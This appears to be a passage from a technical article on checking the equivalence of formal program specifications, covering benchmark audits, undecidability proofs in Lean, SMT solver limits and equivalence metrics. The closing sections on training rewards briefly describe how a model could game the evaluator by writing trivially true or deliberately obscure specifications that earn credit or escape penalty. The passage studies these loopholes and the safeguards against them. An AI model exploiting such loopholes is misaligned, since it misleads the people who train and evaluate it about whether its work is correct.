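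Zeng and colleagues also used their check to look for weak specifications in older Dafny collections. In DafnySynthesis, a set of programs based on short Python exercises, 76.22% of entries passed, compared with 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. The remaining entries aren't necessarily faulty. One example in the paper is a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. Zeng and colleagues attribute its failure to a missing postcondition that the array's length stays the same. But a Dafny array can't change its length, so the extra postcondition excludes no program. The original specification already fixed the result, so the failure must have come from the way the check was set up or from a proof that Dafny didn't find.

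## When equivalence cannot be proved

A prover may fail to find a proof of equivalence for one of three reasons. The specifications may not be equivalent, so no proof exists. They may be equivalent and have a proof that the prover missed. Or they may be equivalent, but no person or machine can currently prove it. CLEVER scores all three cases as zero.

A counterexample would show that the specifications differ, which is one reason VERINA also examines the negation of each implication. Without a counterexample, a failed proof search could mean either that the prover is too weak or that no proof exists.

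### Why no general procedure exists

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of specifications. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

Take any program M that needs no input, and consider two specifications for a function of a natural number x:

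- The output is always 0.
- The output is 1 if M halts within x steps, and 0 otherwise.

If M never halts, both specifications require 0 for every x, so they are equivalent. If M halts after k steps, they disagree at x = k, where one requires 0 and the other 1. In Lean, with `halted x` standing for "M halts within x steps":

```lean
def always_zero (_x y : Nat) : Prop := y = 0

def zero_unless (halted : Nat → Bool) (x y : Nat) : Prop :=
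  y = if halted x then 1 else 0

theorem equivalent_iff_never_halts (halted : Nat → Bool) :
    (∀ x y, always_zero x y ↔ zero_unless halted x y) ↔
    ∀ x, halted x = false := by
  constructor
  · intro h x
    have h0 : (0 : Nat) = if halted x then 1 else 0 := (h x 0).mp rfl
    cases hx : halted x with
    | false => rfl
    | true => simp [hx] at h0
  · intro h x y
    simp [always_zero, zero_unless, h x]
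```

Anyone with a general procedure for equivalence could apply it to these two specifications and learn whether M halts.

Both specifications are easy to evaluate for a given x, since running M for x steps shows which output each one requires. Testing x = 0, 1, 2 and so on will therefore eventually find a difference if there is one. But no number of passed tests proves that the specifications agree, because M might halt one step beyond the largest x tested.

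Some of these equivalences are true but have no Lean proof, assuming that Lean's logic is consistent, so giving the prover more time would not help. If every true equivalence had a Lean proof, we could decide whether any program M halts by running it while searching through all possible Lean proofs in order of length. Either the run would end, or the search would reach a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, which would mean that M never halts. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

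### An equivalence that depends on the Collatz conjecture

A Collatz sequence starts from a positive whole number. If the current number is even, the next one is half of it, and if it is odd, the next one is three times the number plus 1. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1.

Here are two specifications, both with the precondition that `n` is positive:

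```lean
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def reachesOne (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1

def by_sequence (n result : Nat) : Prop :=
  (reachesOne n → result = 1) ∧ (¬ reachesOne n → result = 0)

def always_one (_n result : Nat) : Prop := result = 1
```

The notation `step^[k] n` means applying `step` to `n` `k` times. The specifications are equivalent exactly when the conjecture is true, so a prover would have to settle the conjecture to settle the equivalence. The one-way rule doesn't help, because each specification allows only one output per input, so either implication alone requires the conjecture. The rule would help if the reference left out the second half of `by_sequence`, because the reference would then always allow a result of 1, making `always_one` at least as strong as the reference.

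Testing is also less useful here than in the halting example. A counterexample would be a starting number that never leads to 1. A computer could detect the repetition if the sequence entered another loop, but no finite run could show that the sequence grows for ever. Testing is only sure to find a difference when a computer can evaluate both specifications, and running the sequence isn't always enough to evaluate `by_sequence`.

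Whether such a proof is out of reach depends on the date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI or with heavy AI assistance, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Collatz conjecture was still open at the start of December. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics by AI agents, lists the full conjecture as open, but has a Lean-checked result from September 2026 that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reaches 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. In a post on 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested the Collatz conjecture as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain.

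### Open problems in CLEVER

Two of CLEVER's entries involve open problems, but Sosso and colleagues say the obstacle in both is proving that the program is correct.

Entry 123 asks for a sorted list of the odd numbers in the Collatz sequence from n. For n = 5, the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the answer is [1, 5]. If some sequence grew forever, it would contain infinitely many odd numbers, and no finite list could hold them. A program that tried to follow such a sequence to 1 would never finish. A program that stopped after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000, would miss odd numbers in some sequences. The sequence from 2¹⁰⁰¹, for example, takes 1,001 steps to reach 1, its only odd number.

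Proving two specifications of this task equivalent can be much easier. If both describe the list correctly in different words, the proof only has to relate the two descriptions, and it holds whether or not the sequence ever reaches 1. If some sequence grew forever, though, no program could meet either specification. The audit therefore counts entry 123's reference as sound and the task as infeasible.

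Entry 39 asks for the nth number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. The first five are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89. If there were only 60 such numbers, no output would be correct for n = 61, so proving any program correct for every n would also prove that there are infinitely many. Thakur and colleagues' own program searches through the Fibonacci numbers, and a comment in it marks the missing proof of termination as an open problem. Sosso and colleagues still described the question as open in their 2026 audit.

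This entry also has an unrelated fault that makes the equivalence proof involve the open problem after all. To identify the nth number, the reference requires that there be exactly one set of n − 1 smaller prime Fibonacci numbers. For n = 1, the empty set is always the only such set, so the reference accepts 13 as well as 2. It works as intended for every larger n.

Unlike this reference, a correct specification accepts only 2 for n = 1. If there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, some program meets the reference but returns 13 for n = 1, so CLEVER's theorem that the two specifications are equivalent is false. If there are only finitely many, no program meets either specification, and the theorem is vacuously true. A prover can easily find the disagreement at n = 1, but can't use it to refute the theorem without solving the open problem. Comparing the specifications separately on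 each input would avoid the open problem, since the output 13 for n = 1 would be a counterexample.

### How hard the proofs are in practice

Most benchmark tasks involve no open problem, and their equivalence proofs are just long. Thakur and colleagues' 2025 experiments produced ten equivalence proofs of 16 to 45 lines, averaging about 28, and 36 correctness proofs of 3 to 35 lines, averaging about 13. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to equivalence proofs having no code to work from. A correctness proof can often follow the structure of the program, while an equivalence proof has to relate two abstract descriptions.

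These averages include only proofs that models found within ten minutes. However, among the proofs that Thakur and colleagues wrote themselves for the example problems in their prompts, one correctness proof takes 309 lines, while the equivalence proofs take 29 to 82. The models also found equivalence proofs faster on average than correctness proofs in four of the six set-ups. The greater average length of the models' equivalence proofs is therefore weak evidence that equivalence is harder to prove in general.

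By 2026, the best agents rarely failed for lack of time. These are the outcomes of Claude Opus 4.6's first run in the audit, with one attempt at each of the 161 equivalence proofs:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Equivalence proved | 59 |
| Fault in the reference | 66 |
| Fault in Claude's specification | 9 |
| Fault in both | 1 |
| Two defensible readings | 22 |
| Out of time | 4 |

Of the 102 attempts without a proof, 98 ended with an argument that the specifications differ, and 4 were inconclusive. A prose argument is weaker than a Lean proof of the negation, but many of the 98 arguments included a counterexample that anyone can check.

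Across all of Claude's proving tasks, including correctness proofs, the median attempt cost $1.17 and took about 7 minutes. Attempts that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each.

When the functions are short and the prover is strong, most failures now come from the reference specification rather than from proof search. The reference was at fault in 67 of Claude's 102 unsuccessful attempts, and the description was ambiguous in another 22. Proof search was still the main obstacle in VERINA's 2025 experiment, and it remains a problem for weaker models. Over five rounds of proofs, 170 of Kimi K2.5's 805 attempts failed or ran out of time, compared with 27 of Claude's. CLEVER's tasks are single functions, so equivalence proofs for larger systems could be hard to find.

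### When an SMT solver finds no proof

Training runs in Dafny can't spend an hour on every comparison, and the SMT solver can time out or miss even a simple equivalence. Suppose that the reference and the generated specification both require every number in a sequence to be non-negative:

```dafny
forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] >= 0   // reference
forall v :: v in s ==> v >= 0            // generated
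```

To derive the reference from the generated version, the solver has to apply the second line to `s[i]`, which requires the fact that `s[i]` is in `s`. Solvers choose which values to try by matching patterns in the formula, so they can miss a value that no pattern leads to. A programmer can help by adding `assert s[i] in s`, but in automatic evaluation there is usually nobody to add such hints.

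Dafny proofs can also fail after small changes, so two wordings of the same specification can receive different rewards. An evaluator can make this less likely by running the solver several times with different random seeds and accepting any success. This adds no false acceptances as long as the solver is sound, because each success is a proof.

### How each response can go wrong

There are several ways to deal with equivalences that are hard or impossible to prove, and they risk different errors:

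| Response | Rejects equivalent specifications | Accepts different specifications |
|---|---|---|
| More prover time | Yes, but less often | Only when no program meets either |
| A fixed set of proof tactics | Often | Sometimes, for theorem statements |
| Checks on finitely many cases | Rarely | When the difference lies outside the cases |
| A logic in which equivalence is decidable | Only if the tool runs out of time or memory | No |

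More time can turn a missed proof into a success, but it can't make every true equivalence provable. How much it helps also depends on the kind of search. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Lean statements of mathematical theorems using a search without a language model. The search recognised 65.4% of 407 equivalent pairs, and at most three more pairs with 8.9 times as much computing time. Most of the remaining pairs needed kinds of steps that the search couldn't take.

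For theorem statements, a stronger prover can make the comparison less reliable. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's mathematical library contains proofs of both, so each implies the other, although they are unrelated. This problem mostly doesn't affect program specifications, because a specification is true of some programs and false of others. The exception is a pair of specifications that no program can meet, like the ones behind Claude's two vacuous proofs in CLEVER.

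### Limiting the proof

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEq, a measure of whether a model has correctly translated a mathematical statement from English into Lean, given a reference translation. BEq limits the prover to a fixed set of tactics, which is meant to exclude proofs that ignore one of the two translations.

Lean can recognize some statements as equivalent by computing and unfolding definitions, but this test is too strict. For a natural number n, Lean treats n + 0 and n as the same by definition, but not 0 + n and n. BEq therefore also accepts short proofs of equivalence. It assumes one statement as a theorem and has a language model try to prove the other from it using only eleven tactics, then repeats this in the other direction.

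In their example, both statements concern a finite group, a kind of algebraic structure. One assumes that the group has an even number of elements, and the other that this number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof uses a library fact to convert one assumption into the other and then applies the assumed theorem.

On 200 expert-labelled pairs, BEq was right 90.5% of the time, and all 19 of its errors were rejections of equivalent pairs. *ProofBridge* (2025) points out that the choice of tactics determines what counts as equivalent, and that BEq's tactics can't prove the equivalence of some theorems that differ only in auxiliary variables.

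A later variant, BEq+, replaces the language model with a fixed series of proof strategies. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), it recognised 48.3% of the equivalent pairs in a larger test set, up from 30.9% for a simpler version. It can also accept non-equivalent pairs, because some of its tactics can prove an easy statement without using the other one. BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected or built as a hard test.

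Their own solution is to let a language model write a proof by any method. A program then checks that the finished proof depends on the other statement and reaches the goal through permitted steps, such as rewriting with an equation from the library. When GPT-5.6 Sol was free to use any method, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the program rejected all of these proofs. With the best prompt, the program accepted proofs for 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search without a model.

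A fixed set of tactics is less useful for program specifications. It would guard against a problem that these specifications mostly don't have, and it would reject many correct ones. For example, BEq's eleven tactics include none for induction, so BEq would probably fail to prove that CLEVER's Fibonacci relation matches Lean's library function. Requiring a program that provably meets the specification is a more direct way to exclude vacuous proofs.

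### Checking finitely many cases

An evaluator can also check all inputs up to some size instead of all inputs. For `removeElement`, the inputs could be arrays of at most three elements, each of them 0, 1 or 2. There are 40 such arrays and 102 ways to pair one with a valid index. If the outputs have the same limits, each pair has 40 possible outputs, which makes 4,080 cases. A computer can quickly evaluate both postconditions in every case.

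This would expose the postcondition that fixes only the length, but like VERINA's tests, it would miss an error that appears only in longer arrays. In the halting example, a check up to x = 1,000 would accept the two specifications as equivalent for any program that halts after more than 1,000 steps.

An equivalent specification always passes if the evaluator can evaluate every case exactly. But if a postcondition quantifies over all integers, the evaluator has to limit which of those integers it checks too. For example, if a specification requires an integer with a certain property to exist, and the only such integer lies outside the limits, the check wrongly rejects a correct output.

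### Logics in which equivalence is decidable

Some logics are simple enough that a program can always determine whether two formulas are equivalent. Hardware engineers use one such logic to describe how signals in a chip may change over time. The signals have a fixed number of bits, and each formula corresponds to a machine with finitely many states. To compare two formulas, a program searches a finite graph for a sequence of signals that only one of them allows. The halting example doesn't apply to this logic, because a fixed number of bits can't describe a program with unlimited memory.

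*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to score hardware specifications written by language models. A function in Cadence Jasper, a commercial verification tool, checks whether each generated assertion is equivalent to an expert-written one and, if not, whether either implies the other. *FVEval* counts one-way implication as partial equivalence. GPT-4o's assertions were equivalent to the expert's in 45.6% of 79 cases, and at least partially equivalent in 58.2%.

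Partial equivalence can give credit to an assertion that checks nothing. In one task, the assertion should check that data entering a queue eventually leaves it. GPT-4o's version omits the `strong` operator, which requires the data to leave eventually. Without `strong`, the assertion fails only if the data can no longer leave. This never happens, because the data could always leave in the next cycle, so the assertion is always true. The reference implies any assertion that is always true, so GPT-4o got partial credit.

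A decidable logic avoids both kinds of error in principle, but the number of states can grow exponentially, so a tool may still run out of time or memory. Such a logic also can't express everything found in software specifications. For example, a postcondition about arrays of any length can't be encoded in a fixed number of bits.

Parts of a software specification can still belong to a decidable logic. Many preconditions, such as `k < s.size`, only compare sums and differences of integers, and programs can decide formulas of this kind. An evaluator could use such a program for preconditions and reserve the slower proof search for postconditions.

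### What a false rejection does to training

A benchmark that rejects correct specifications understates a model's ability. In training, false rejections also change what the model learns. Suppose a model writes eight specifications for the same task. Four are wrong and the other four are equivalent to the reference, but the prover can confirm only the two that resemble the reference. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so under GRPO the two confirmed specifications have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six have about −0.58. Training therefore discourages the two unconfirmed correct specifications as much as the four wrong ones.

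The model would learn to write specifications that are easy to prove equivalent to the references, which may mean imitating their style. That does little harm on tasks where a simple style is adequate. On tasks where the prover can't confirm any correct specification, all eight answers get 0 and the model learns nothing. False acceptances are more dangerous because training then reinforces wrong specifications.

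Partial credit can reduce the effect of a missed proof. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematical research into Lean that uses BEq+ as part of its reward. A statement gets 0.5 for this part if BEq+ proves only one direction, so a near miss earns more than an unrelated statement. This rule would need a safeguard for program specifications. If the precondition is right, a postcondition that is `True` or contradictory would still earn 0.5, because either one passes in one direction.

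A training run could also leave out specifications for which the evaluator finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. Correct specifications would then not be counted as wrong just because the prover failed. But a wrong specification would also go unpenalized if it were so complicated that neither the prover nor the tests could show it was wrong, which would encourage the model to write obscure specifications. The evaluator could limit this by running the prover longer on undecided cases before leaving them out.
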